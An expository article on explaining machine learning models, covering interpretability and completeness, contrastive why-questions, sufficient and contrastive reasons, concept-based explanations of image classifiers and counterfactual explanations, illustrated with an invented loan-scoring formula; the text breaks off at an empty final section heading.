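# Explanations of machine learning models that answer "why" and "what if", and how their interpretability and completeness are measured

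## What it means to explain a model's output

A machine learning model is a computer program built from examples. Developers supply the examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit them. Lenders use such models to score applicants, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The people affected by these outputs often want to know the reasons for them. The research field that tries to provide reasons is called explainable artificial intelligence or interpretability, and much of it concerns two questions. *Explaining Explanations to Society* (Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, 2019) describes these as why an output happened and how it could have changed. In the paper's example, an applicant who is refused a loan wants to know which attribute stood in the way and what would have to be different. Another $1,000 of monthly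 income might be enough, but the applicant cannot change their gender or ethnicity.

### Models, features and the decision boundary

A model computes a mathematical function. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) writes it as F: X → Y, which assigns an output in Y to each input in X. An input is a list of values, one for each feature, such as income and debt for a loan application or the brightness of every pixel for a photograph. In supervised learning, Räz's main focus, developers start with examples whose correct outputs are known. A training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine which function it computes, to make the error on those examples small. Developers check the result on other examples that they kept out of training.

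A model's output is often a number, which a separate rule turns into an action. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the example of a spam filter that discards a message when the predicted probability of spam exceeds a threshold.

An invented loan model has all of these parts and is small enough to work by hand:

score = income − 2 × debt + 5 × years employed

Income and debt are in thousands, and the lender approves any application that scores 40 or more. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and two years in employment scores 40 − 20 + 10 = 30, so the lender refuses.

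The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output switches, here from refusal to approval. In this model, the switch happens where the score is exactly 40. With three features, the boundary is a plane, but among people with two years in employment it reduces to the line income = 30 + 2 × debt. Someone who earns 30 and owes nothing is on that line, as is someone who earns 60 and owes 15. The lender approves both but would refuse either of them if they earned slightly less. The applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 is on the refusal side. More complicated models can have boundaries that curve and fold in thousands of dimensions and are impossible to draw.

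A question about an output is a question about the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes an explanation of how a model works from an explanation of how the world works, and it is easy to mistake the first for the second. Lipton imagines a collection of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier trained on these pictures might label every orange object a basketball. The object's color would then correctly explain the label, even though it is a poor reason to call something a basketball. In the same way, a correct explanation of the loan refusal does not establish whether the applicant would have repaid.

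### Why a neural network's parameters do not explain it

The loan model has very few parameters, and each has a plain meaning. A thousand of debt subtracts two points, and a year in employment adds five. Neural networks, the kind of model behind most recent progress in artificial intelligence, are different. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as layers of connected processing units called neurons. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, which training adjusts. A neuron typically multiplies each number from the previous layer by its weight, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. In a network for images, the early layers may come to respond to edges and the later ones to faces or whole objects. These internal patterns are also called features, or learned features, because no programmer wrote them in.

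Suppose the lender replaced the formula with a neural network and gave the refused applicant a file with all its weights. The applicant would have everything that determined the refusal but would hardly understand it any better. A weight in the middle of the network multiplies an intermediate quantity that nobody has a name for, so it can't be read as a rule like "a thousand of debt lowers the score by two points". Even ResNet, a well-known image classifier that is much smaller than today's language models, does too much arithmetic for a person to follow. It has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion operations to classify one picture, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). A person who did one operation a second, without sleep, would need more than 300 years to work through a single classification.

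The people who build these systems are not much better able than the applicant to explain their outputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that developers of general-purpose AI understand little about how their models work internally.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Rudin calls a model a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to understand, or if its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks tend to be too complicated, while the company behind COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions, keeps its model secret. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand the model well enough if the company published it.

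One way to get an explanation is to build a model that people can read instead of a black box. Rudin's example is a list of rules that a learning algorithm extracted from Florida court data. The whole model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors; otherwise it predicts no arrest. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-rating company, trains its credit models by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and cites interpretability as a motive. The loan formula above is a simplified version of such a model.

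Under Lipton's strictest test, a model is simple enough to read if a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The loan model and Rudin's rule list both pass. But Lipton warns against calling whole families of models readable. A weighted sum over thousands of features fails the test, as does a large network, and a very deep decision tree (a branching sequence of yes-or-no questions) can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Readability depends on the particular model's size and on whether its features mean anything to the reader.

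The alternative is to leave the complicated model as it is and explain it afterwards, which researchers call post hoc explanation. Rudin uses the term for building a second model meant to replicate most of the behaviour of the first. Lipton uses it more widely, for anything that conveys useful information about a model after training. This could be a sentence in ordinary language, a picture that marks the influential part of an image, or a similar past case, such as an earlier tumour that the model treats much like the one it has labelled malignant. He adds that people explain themselves this way too, since the process by which they make a decision may differ from the process by which they later explain it.

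A readable model serves as its own explanation. The loan formula, for example, is what produced the refusal, so showing someone the formula cannot misdescribe the model. A post hoc explanation is separate from the model, so evaluators have to check both whether people can follow it and how well it matches the model.

### Interpretability and completeness

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues turned those two demands into two standards, interpretability and completeness. They define the goal of interpretability as describing a system's internals in a way humans can understand. Success depends on "the cognition, knowledge, and biases of the user", because the description has to be simple enough for that person to grasp and use vocabulary they find meaningful. A loan officer may therefore understand an explanation that the applicant cannot.

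The goal of completeness is to accurately describe how a system operates. An explanation is more complete when it lets someone anticipate what the system will do in more situations. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues later put this more briefly, saying that the explanation should be true to the model. This definition is slightly different, because "This application scored 30" is true to the loan model but doesn't help anyone anticipate the next case. To count as very complete, an explanation must be true to the model and also help people anticipate its behavior in a range of cases.

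Three explanations of the refusal show how the standards work. A lender might tell the applicant, "Your debt was too high." This is easy to understand but a weak guide to the model's other decisions. A person with the same debt and the same two years in employment, but an income of 60, scores 50 and gets the loan. The lender might instead explain that applicants with two years in employment need an income of at least 30 plus twice their debt. This is slightly harder to understand, but it gives the model's decision for every applicant with that length of employment. The full formula, together with the threshold of 40, gives the decision for all applicants.

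When a model is this small, its complete explanation is also readable. Gilpin and colleagues note that a deep neural network can also be explained completely, by revealing all its mathematical operations and parameters. This is complete by definition, because anyone with that list can in principle compute the network's output for any input, but doing so by hand could take centuries for a single image. Gilpin and colleagues regard making explanations both interpretable and complete as the central challenge of the field.

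European judges have since met the same problem in a dispute over a telephone contract. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, sets out what the customer can demand. Whoever is responsible for the automated decision must describe the procedure actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data were used and how. Merely communicating an algorithm does not meet that requirement. According to datenrecht.ch, a site on data law, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of each step is sufficient. The court was interpreting data protection law rather than proposing a theory of explanation, but its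 ruling means that a complete explanation is not enough if the customer cannot understand it. The explanation must also match the procedure actually used.

### What an explanation can be about

Two explanations of the same network may both be correct but share no content, because they answer different questions. Gilpin and colleagues sort explanations of deep networks by the question they answer.

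Some explanations address processing, or why a particular input leads to a particular output. This is like explaining a program's execution trace, the record of what it did on one run. The full trace is far too long, so an explanation has to reduce it. One way is to build a proxy model, a simple model that imitates the network on all inputs or only near one, so that people can read it instead. Another is to draw a salience map, which highlights the small part of the computation or input that matters most for the output.

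Other explanations describe what information the network contains, much as one might describe a program's internal data structures. ResNet's billions of operations are organized into about 100 layers, and researchers can study the information in a whole layer, a single neuron, or a combination of neurons. One method is to reuse a layer for a different task. Gilpin and colleagues cite an object-classification network in which the output of an internal layer was enough for a simple second model to tell bird species apart. The layer evidently held information about birds that went beyond the original task.

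For a neural network that assesses loan applications, "why was this application refused?" is a question about processing, and "does any neuron track the ratio of debt to income?" is a question about representation. Answering the second doesn't necessarily answer the first, because the network may represent the ratio even if it had no effect on this decision.

Gilpin and colleagues also describe explanation-producing systems, which are designed to make their own behaviour easier to interpret. Some use an attention mechanism, which gives each part of the input a weight, and these weights show which information passed through the network. Others answer a question, for instance about a photograph, and also generate a sentence beginning with "because". Developers train the part that generates these sentences on large collections of human explanations. In one system in the survey, the network produces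 its answer first and then generates an explanation that depends on that answer.

### Outside methods and the model's own words

An explanation of a model that people cannot read directly can come from either of two sources. The first is an outside method that an investigator uses to probe the model. Some methods measure what happens inside the network. Others need only what Räz calls black-box access, the ability to feed in inputs and read the outputs. For example, an investigator who had never seen the loan model's formula could resubmit the refused application with a debt of 11 instead of 10 and see the score fall from 30 to 28. A few more trials, changing one feature at a time, would recover all three coefficients.

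The second source is the text the model itself generates. A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and generates text as output, so a user can ask it for a decision and then for the reason. Many recent language models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer.

Suppose a lender gave the refused application to a language model, and the model returned a refusal with the comment that the debt was too high for the income. The comment reads like the loan officer's explanation, and the applicant may well find it easier to follow than any table of probes. It is also an output of the same network, so an investigator can test it the same way as a description from outside, for example by lowering the debt in the application and checking whether the model still refuses it.

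## Why-questions and what answers them

An applicant refused for a loan who asks "Why?" may want to know why the lender turned them down but accepted a neighbour, why this year's application failed when last year's succeeded, or why the lender refused outright instead of offering a smaller loan. A good answer to one of these questions may be useless for the others. Philosophers of science were working on this problem long before deep neural networks existed, and researchers who explain models have borrowed a good deal from them.

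### Why this rather than that

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, starts from the claim that to explain something is to answer a question that begins with "why". Anyone who wants a theory of explanation therefore has to work out what such questions ask. He identifies a why-question by its topic, its contrast class and its relevance relation. The topic, P, is the fact that puzzles the asker. The contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes P. The relevance relation determines what kind of reason counts as an answer, such as an event that led up to P, a standing condition, a motive or a function. Someone who answers "P, in contrast to the rest, because A" claims that P is true, that the other alternatives are false, that A is true, and that A is a reason of the right kind.

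The same words can express different questions. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he ate it rather than a pear, and a good answer is that Eve offered him an apple. If they want to know why he didn't refuse it, they are asking about his motives. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* adds a third question, which is why Adam, rather than Satan, ate the apple.

Whether a why-question arises depends on what the people involved already accept. For van Fraassen, their shared background must imply that P is true and the alternatives are false. An applicant can't sensibly ask why the model refused them if a clerk rejected the form for a missing signature before the model ran.

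In the simplest case, "Why P?" means "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is a single alternative called the contrast case. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and concluded that people want contrastive explanations, even when they leave Q unspoken and expect the listener to infer it. His running example is an imaginary classifier that sorts pictures of arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. It labels a picture as a beetle rather than a spider because the animal has six legs and spiders have eight. The number of legs doesn't explain why it chose "beetle" rather than "fly", because flies also have six. In Miller's simplified table, beetles and flies differ only in their number of eyes, with two for beetles and five for flies.

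According to Miller, Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some why-questions are plain, meaning they imply no contrast. People tend to ask these out of curiosity, and answering them requires an unbroken causal account. Van Bouwel and Weber also distinguish contrasts between two properties of one thing, between two things, and between two times. For example, a loan applicant might submit identical details two years in a row and be approved only the first time. If the lender retrained the model in between, the explanation is a fact about the training, so a list of the applicant's features would not include it.

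### Causes that make the difference

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) asks how an answer to "Why P rather than Q?" must relate to Q. The answer can't always be an explanation of P followed by the observation that P ruled out Q, because P and Q are often compatible. In one of his examples, Smith contracted paresis, a disease that syphilis can lead to, and Jones did not. Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones from contracting it too. The contrast is explained by the fact that only Smith had untreated syphilis.

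David Lewis had proposed a better rule, which explains why P happened rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979, and Monash's invitation explains why, since it would not have caused a visit to Oxford. Lipton supposes that Oxford had invited him too. Monash's invitation would still satisfy Lewis's rule, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash. Lipton therefore looks for an actual difference between the two cases, which is often a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. For example, steroids would explain why Johnson beat Christie only if Johnson took them and Christie did not.

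The loan formula (income − 2 × debt + 5 × years employed, with approval at 40) behaves in the same way. The refused applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and two years in employment. One neighbour differs only in earning 60 and gets the loan. Another differs only in owing 2 and also gets it. The lender refused the applicant and accepted the first neighbour because of income. When the second neighbour is the contrast case, the correct answer is debt. The answer changes with the contrast case, even though the refusal and the model are the same in both comparisons.

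Lipton also explains why people use contrasts. Asking a plain "why?" often amounts to asking what would have been different earlier if the outcome had not occurred. That question is badly indeterminate, since Johnson, for example, could have lost in a great many ways. Naming a contrast case narrows the question and holds fixed everything the two cases share, including similarities the asker doesn't know about. Lipton imagines that his car is emitting black smoke and that God gives him a full deduction of the smoke from laws and conditions. Many of the causes in the deduction also make the car run, so removing one might only stop the engine. To repair the car, he would do better to ask what distinguishes it from the same car when it runs normally.

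His account works less well when the two cases differ in several ways, a difficulty he acknowledges but does not resolve. For example, a third neighbour has an income of 60, a debt of 5 and two years in employment. Either difference alone would have been enough to get the refused applicant a loan, so comparing the two cases does not show which one explains the different outcomes.

### Evidence for one output against another

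When a model chooses among many outputs, there may be some evidence for each, so answers can be better or worse by degrees. Van Fraassen judges an answer partly by how far it favours the topic over its alternatives, which is not the same as how probable it makes the topic. In his schematic example, ten outcomes each start with a probability of 0.099. Given the answer, the topic's probability falls to 0.090 and the others fall far below that. The answer therefore favours the topic over its alternatives while making it less probable than before.

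Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, built a method for classifiers on the idea of contrast. They object that most methods show why an input points to the model's output without showing why it rules out the alternatives. Their measure of how strongly evidence e supports h against h′ is

weight of evidence = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | h′) ]

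where P(e | h) is the probability of seeing e if h is true. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of people with flu have a fever, as do 20% of people with a cold and 80% of people with bronchitis. A fever then has a weight of log 4 for flu against a cold, and a weight of log 1, which is zero, for flu against bronchitis. It explains one diagnosis and contributes nothing to the other. When there are very many possible outputs, the researchers suggest eliminating them in stages, for example by explaining first why a disease is viral rather than bacterial and then why it is one particular virus.

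A better answer can also make a worse one irrelevant. Van Fraassen borrows a case from Nancy Cartwright in which a university admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but women tended to apply to the departments with the lowest admission rates. Once we know that Janet applied in history, the fact that she is a woman adds nothing to the explanation of why the university rejected her, even if it seemed relevant before. Likewise, an investigator who finds that a model's rejections correlate with some feature of the applicants needs to check whether another fact makes that feature irrelevant before offering it as the reason.

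### What people ask

Miller arranges explanatory questions on a ladder adapted from Pearl and Mackenzie's work on causation. At the bottom are what-questions, such as "what happened?", which an explainer may be able to answer by association, inferring unobserved events from observed ones. Next are how-questions, which require intervention, meaning that the explainer simulates a change and checks whether the event still happens. Miller puts "what if?" here. Why-questions are at the top because answering them requires undoing events that happened and simulating alternatives.

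That top rung is much easier to reach for a model than for a person. Lipton remarks that we would really like to compare Smith with himself in a world where he did not have paresis. Nobody can do that, so we compare him with Jones instead. A lender can resubmit the same application to a model with one entry changed, and if the model itself has not changed, any change in the output is due to that entry. This doesn't remove the indeterminacy Lipton describes, since many alterations may lead to approval.

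Miller cites studies by Lim and Dey, who found that users of context-aware applications, which adapt to the user's situation, commonly asked "Why not ...?" Such a question states its contrast case, and Miller adds that it also points to the part of the model that the asker doesn't understand. With a bare "Why?", the explainer has to guess the contrast case. The obvious guess is that "Why P?" means "Why P rather than not-P?", but Miller, citing Lipton, warns that a full answer to this would list all the causes of P. When a model can only approve or refuse, adding "rather than approved" therefore hardly narrows the question, though naming a particular neighbour would.

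### Cause, reasoning and justification

Even when the contrast case is settled, someone who asks "why" may want the cause of an output, the reasoning that produced it, or its justification. Gilpin and colleagues distinguish "why" from "why-should" questions. Miller, following Biran and Cotton, describes a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which does not necessarily explain how the decision was made.

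A second invented lender approves applicants who have a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower doesn't), or who have both a high income and low debt. It refuses an applicant with no guarantor, a low income and high debt. The lender can give the missing guarantor as the cause, because the application would have succeeded with one.

Two programs can follow the rule but reason differently. One might check for a guarantor, find none, read the low income and stop before reading the debt. Another might read the debt first and never reach the income. Both give the same output for every possible application, so no experiment on inputs and outputs alone can tell them apart, yet a true description of how the first reached its refusal would be false of the second.

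To justify the refusal, the lender would have to argue that people in this position should not get loans, perhaps because too many of them fail to repay. This may be a good argument, but it gives no information about the program. The same justification would fit the refusal if it came from a faulty program that refused everybody. The reasons that a language model states need the same sorting, since a sentence that begins with "because" may be an attempt at any of these.

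### When the asking stops

Gilpin and colleagues suggest that an explainer has answered a why-question when the asker can no longer keep asking why. By that standard, hardly anyone has ever answered one, because each answer can prompt another why. The lender refused the applicant, who had a low income and no guarantor, because its rule requires a guarantor or a higher income. It adopted the rule because earlier borrowers with neither had defaulted. Some of them perhaps defaulted because they lost their jobs, and the next question would be about the labour market. Miller points out that causes can run back to the Big Bang, and yet most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops.

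The test goes wrong because each new "why" changes the question. On van Fraassen's account, a question has its own topic and contrast class, and a good answer to it remains good when the asker moves on to another question. Miller imagines a conversation between a person and his arthropod classifier. The person asks why the picture shows a spider rather than a beetle, and the program replies that the animal has eight legs. The person then asks how it arrived at eight, how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and why it didn't choose an octopus. The replies concern the counting, the training examples and the program's purpose. They answer new questions, and the first answer was complete without them.

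Gilpin and colleagues may mean only that this particular asker has no more questions. That would be useful to know, but it is a fact about the asker, who may have accepted a false explanation or given up. Their survey repeats a warning that relying on human judgement can lead researchers to build persuasive systems rather than transparent ones.

### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

When a model M is a fixed function, researchers can define an answer to a why-question without considering whether it satisfies anyone. Alexey Ignatiev, João Marques-Silva and others have developed such definitions, and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) gives them. Let F be the set of all possible inputs, v the actual input, vⱼ the value of feature j in v, and k the model's output, so that M(v) = k.

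A set of features S is sufficient if:

for every x in F, if xⱼ = vⱼ for all j in S, then M(x) = k.

A set of features S is sufficient if fixing their values keeps the output the same, whatever happens to the features outside S. A sufficient reason, which Canizales and colleagues call an abductive explanation, is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. They treat it as an answer to "Why is the prediction k?"

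A set of features C is able to change the output if:

for some x in F, xⱼ = vⱼ for all j outside C, and M(x) ≠ k.

A contrastive reason is a smallest such set. It answers the question of how the output could have been different. In both definitions, "smallest" means that the set has no superfluous feature, though another reason may have fewer features.

For the applicant with no guarantor, low income and high debt, the sufficient reasons for refusal are {no guarantor, low income} and {no guarantor, high debt}. Either pair guarantees refusal whatever the value of the remaining feature. The missing guarantor alone does not, since an applicant with high income and low debt would still be approved. The contrastive reasons are {guarantor} and {income, debt}. Adding a guarantor would change the decision by itself, but without one the applicant would have to change both income and debt.

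Each sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. For example, {no guarantor, low income} shares the guarantor feature with the first contrastive reason and income with the second. A set that shares a member with every set in a collection is called a hitting set. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive reasons, and the reverse is also true, so either list determines the other.

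Suppose a sufficient set S and a contrastive reason C had no feature in common. Then changing only the features in C could alter the output while S stayed fixed, so S would not be sufficient. Every sufficient set must therefore hit, or share a feature with, every contrastive reason. Conversely, suppose S hits every contrastive reason but isn't sufficient. Then some change to the features outside S alters the output, so those features include a contrastive reason that S doesn't hit, a contradiction. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the sets that hit every contrastive reason, and the smallest sufficient sets are the smallest such hitting sets. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that the contrastive reasons are exactly the sets that hit every sufficient set, and likewise for the smallest ones.

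To find one sufficient reason, an investigator can start with all the features and try to release them one by one, keeping a feature only if releasing it would allow the output to change. For the refused applicant, this gives {no guarantor, high debt} if income is released first and {no guarantor, low income} if debt is released first. Both are correct, so which one the applicant hears depends on the order of the search. Neither is much use as advice, because each lists features that led to the refusal but not which changes would reverse it. Contrastive reasons are more practical because they name the features to change, while counterfactual explanations give how far to change them.

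A sufficient reason can also be nearly uninformative. In the loan formula, an income of 50, a debt of zero or four years in employment would each have earned the first applicant approval without any other change. Each feature is thus a contrastive reason by itself, and a set that includes all three is the entire application, so the entire application is the sufficient reason for the refusal. But if the lender offers these loans only to people in their first three years of employment, the third year would raise the score only to 35. Years employed then drops out, and income and debt become the sufficient reason. The sufficient reason therefore depends on F, the inputs that count as possible, as well as on the model and the applicant.

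The formal definition is also looser than "Why P rather than Q?" because it requires only that the output become something other than k. This makes no difference when there are two possible outputs, but for a classifier with a hundred labels, a contrastive reason may change the output to any of the other ninety-nine. An investigator interested in a particular Q would have to replace M(x) ≠ k with M(x) = Q.

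### Several causes, each of them enough

Suppose an applicant to the second lender has a guarantor, a high income and low debt, and the lender approves the application. Which of these facts caused the approval?

A natural test of whether a fact caused the output is whether the output would have been different without it. Here the loan would still have been approved without the guarantor, because the income and debt were sufficient, or with a lower income or a higher debt, because the guarantor was. No single change reverses the output, so no fact passes the test. Trying one change at a time was enough to recover the loan formula, but here it would produce an empty list, and a reader might conclude that nothing in the application mattered. Psychologists have long recognised such cases. Miller cites Kelley's category of multiple sufficient causes, in which any one of several causes is enough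 to produce an event.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl respond by testing sets of facts. In Miller's informal summary, a set is an actual cause of an event if the facts and the event all occurred, the event would not have occurred under some other values of those facts, and the set contains nothing irrelevant. Removing the guarantor and lowering the income together leads to a refusal, so {guarantor, high income} is a cause of the approval, as is {guarantor, low debt}. High income and low debt do not form a cause, because the guarantor still secures approval when both change.

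These two causes are also the applicant's contrastive reasons. By the duality, the sufficient reasons are {guarantor} and {high income, low debt}, which match the two ways to get approved under the lender's rule. These sufficient reasons are probably the more natural explanation for this applicant, who had a guarantor but whose income and debt would have been enough without one.

Halpern and Pearl's formal definition of 2005 goes further than Miller's summary because it allows an investigator, under certain restrictions, to test one fact while setting others to values they didn't have. If the income is set to low, the guarantor makes the difference between approval and refusal. If the guarantor is removed, the high income makes the difference, and so does the low debt. Each of the three is therefore a cause on its own. Investigators who report "the causes" of an output need to say which definition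 they used, because the informal conditions produce two pairs and the formal ones produce three separate facts.

### Reasons over concepts instead of pixels

Three yes-or-no features allow only eight applications, so anyone can check the reasons by hand, but a black-and-white picture of 100 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions. To confirm that a set of pixels is sufficient, an investigator has to show that every version with the same values for those pixels gets the same output. Investigators usually use a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. They translate the network into such conditions, then add the conditions that the chosen pixels keep their values and that the output is different. If the solver proves that no input satisfies all of them, the set is sufficient. According to Canizales and colleagues, the computation needed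 to solve these problems makes the methods hard to apply to state-of-the-art models. Even when a proof succeeds, the resulting set of pixels may mean nothing to the person who wanted a reason.

They therefore define the two kinds of reason in terms of concepts, such as "harbour" or "forest". They divide an image classifier into an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a head, which turns the embedding into a label. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the embedding space. To find these directions without hand-labelled pictures, they use CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. They average CLIP's representations of several captions about a concept and fit linear maps between CLIP's space and the classifier's.

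The researchers can then erase a concept by changing the embedding so that the concept's strength falls to zero while the rest changes as little as possible. They define a sufficient reason as a smallest set of concepts that preserves the label when they erase all the others in their vocabulary. A contrastive reason is a smallest set of concepts that changes the label when they erase it and keep the others.

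Their vocabularies contain between 150 and 300 concepts, so trying every combination is still infeasible. They therefore assume that the head is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the label away from the original. If the label stays the same when every concept outside a set is erased, it then also stays the same when only some of them are erased, so a single run of the head is enough to check the set. One of their search algorithms also uses the duality. It forms a minimal hitting set of the contrastive reasons found so far and tests whether that set is sufficient. If it isn't, the algorithm finds a new contrastive reason. Canizales and colleagues report experimental support for monotonicity, but if it fails for a picture, the method can certify a set that isn't sufficient.

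The researchers tested CLIP and two other families of image classifier, ResNet18 and VGG19, on pictures of animals and everyday objects and on satellite images. They grouped pictures that a classifier had labelled correctly as the same thing, or had mislabelled in the same way, and looked for reasons that recurred within each group. In each of the four groups they report most fully, at least one way of erasing concepts produced five or fewer reasons that together covered every picture. Reasons with one or two concepts tended to cover more pictures than longer ones. For example, "harbour" alone was sufficient for some correctly labelled ships, and "forest" for some deer. When they split a group in half at random, the most frequent reasons were usually similar in both halves.

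Finding sufficient reasons takes less computation than it used to, but it can still take too much. One erasure method, LEACE, needs so much calculation that the searches found no sufficient reasons with it in any of the four groups. Successful searches could return very long lists. For pictures of lakes that VGG19 had mistaken for pasture, one combination of methods found more than 10,000 sufficient reasons per picture on average, so the researchers look for the few that recur. They also left out pictures for which a method could not preserve the label even with every concept kept, so the coverage figures apply only to the remaining pictures.

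"Sufficient" has a weaker meaning here than in the original definition. Under that definition, if low income and no guarantor are a sufficient reason for a refusal, everyone with those two values is refused. The test here starts from one picture's embedding and only erases concepts from it, so "harbour" can be a sufficient reason for the label "ship" even if the classifier doesn't label every picture of a harbour as a ship. With the researchers' own erasure method, any part of the embedding that the vocabulary doesn't describe remains and may contribute to the label.

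The researchers also used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to judge which concepts were relevant to each label. More of the reasons were plausible than implausible, but many mixed relevant concepts with irrelevant ones. One of the reasons that covered the most ships combined "boat", "sea" and "wreck" with "sausage". This could mean that the classifier relies on accidental features of its training pictures, or it could be an artefact of the method. VGG19 had the most implausible reasons, and Canizales and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the linear maps between its space and CLIP's rather than the classifier itself.

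## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the output

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "If your debt had been 5 instead of 10, you would have got the loan." A counterfactual explanation of a model's output is an input close to the original for which the model gives a different output. A contrastive reason for the loan refusal might name only the debt, whereas the counterfactual also gives an amount of debt at which the loan would have been approved.

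### Nearest possible worlds

A counterfactual concerns something that never happened, so it isn't obvious what makes it true. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis answered in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. On his account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. His opening example is that kangaroos would topple over if they had no tails. In some possible worlds tailless kangaroos stay upright on crutches, but those worlds are too unlike ours to make the claim false.

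Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, applied this idea to automated decisions. They started from some philosophers' view that a person who knows something would not believe it if it were false. They changed this condition slightly, so that if a person would stop believing p if q were false, then q explains why they believe p. q may still be a bad reason for the belief, as in one of their examples, where someone trusts a person more because that person is a Capricorn.

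In a counterfactual explanation of a model's output, the score was p because certain variables had certain values, and it would have been p′ if those variables had taken different values while all others stayed the same. Ideally, the new values differ from the old ones as little as possible. Anyone who can run the model can check such a claim in one attempt.

How to measure closeness remains a difficulty. Wachter and colleagues note that philosophers have debated the question for decades without agreeing, but a counterfactual explanation of a model requires someone to choose a formula.

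### How the search works

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues turn training around: they hold the network's weights fixed and adjust the input. For an original input x and a target output y′, they look for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is proportional to the square of the difference between the model's output and the target. The second is the distance between the new input and the original. A larger λ gives more weight to reaching the target relative to staying close to the original input. In practice, the search finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target.

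Distance needs a common scale, because a thousand of income and a year of employment are not comparable as they stand. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature k by its median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD measures how much people typically differ on a feature. If five borrowers have debts of 2, 5, 10, 15 and 40, the median debt is 10. Their distances from it are 8, 5, 0, 5 and 30, so the MAD is the median of those distances, 5. The borrower who owes 40 hardly affects the MAD but raises the more common standard deviation a good deal. A feature that varies widely between people has a large MAD, so a given change in it counts for less.

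The refused applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and two years in employment. The loan formula (income − 2 × debt + 5 × years employed) gives a score of 30, and the required score is 40. The applicant would reach 40 with 10 more income, 5 less debt or two more years in employment. In this example, the median absolute deviations (MADs) among the lender's customers are 8 for income, 5 for debt and 4 for years employed.

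| Counterfactual | Change | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 50 | +10 | 10 / 8 = 1.25 |
| Debt of 5 | −5 | 5 / 5 = 1 |
| Four years employed | +2 | 2 / 4 = 0.5 |

The nearest counterfactual is the one with longer employment. No combination of changes is nearer, because changing years employed adds 20 points per unit of distance, compared with 10 for debt and 8 for income. But it is also the only one of the three changes that the applicant can achieve only by waiting.

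The search gets closer to this answer as λ increases. With λ at 0.01, the best compromise is 3.5 years in employment and a score of 37.5. With λ at 0.1, it is 3.95 years and 39.75. The score approaches 40 from below but never reaches it, so a lender that reported the raw result would describe an application it would still refuse. The lender has to round up to four years or aim slightly above the threshold, then run the model again to check.

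With a neural network, the search can also settle on an input that is better than its immediate neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start several searches from random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

Their experiments show that the counterfactuals depend heavily on the distance formula. They trained a small network to predict first-year law school grades from a student's race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, using data that code race as 0 for white and 1 for black. Then they asked what changes to these inputs would have given each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the answers included a race of 0.3. After they forced race to be 0 or 1, one student needed a grade average of 8.4 and another an average of −1.6, although the students' real averages ran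 from 2.4 to 3.7. Exam scores cover a much wider range of numbers than grade averages, so even an absurd change in a grade average added relatively little to the distance.

When distances were weighted by median absolute deviation (MAD), the counterfactuals left every student's grade average unchanged. For one student, an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3 would have been enough to produce the target output. But for both black students, the counterfactual raised the exam score and also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

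### What makes a good counterfactual

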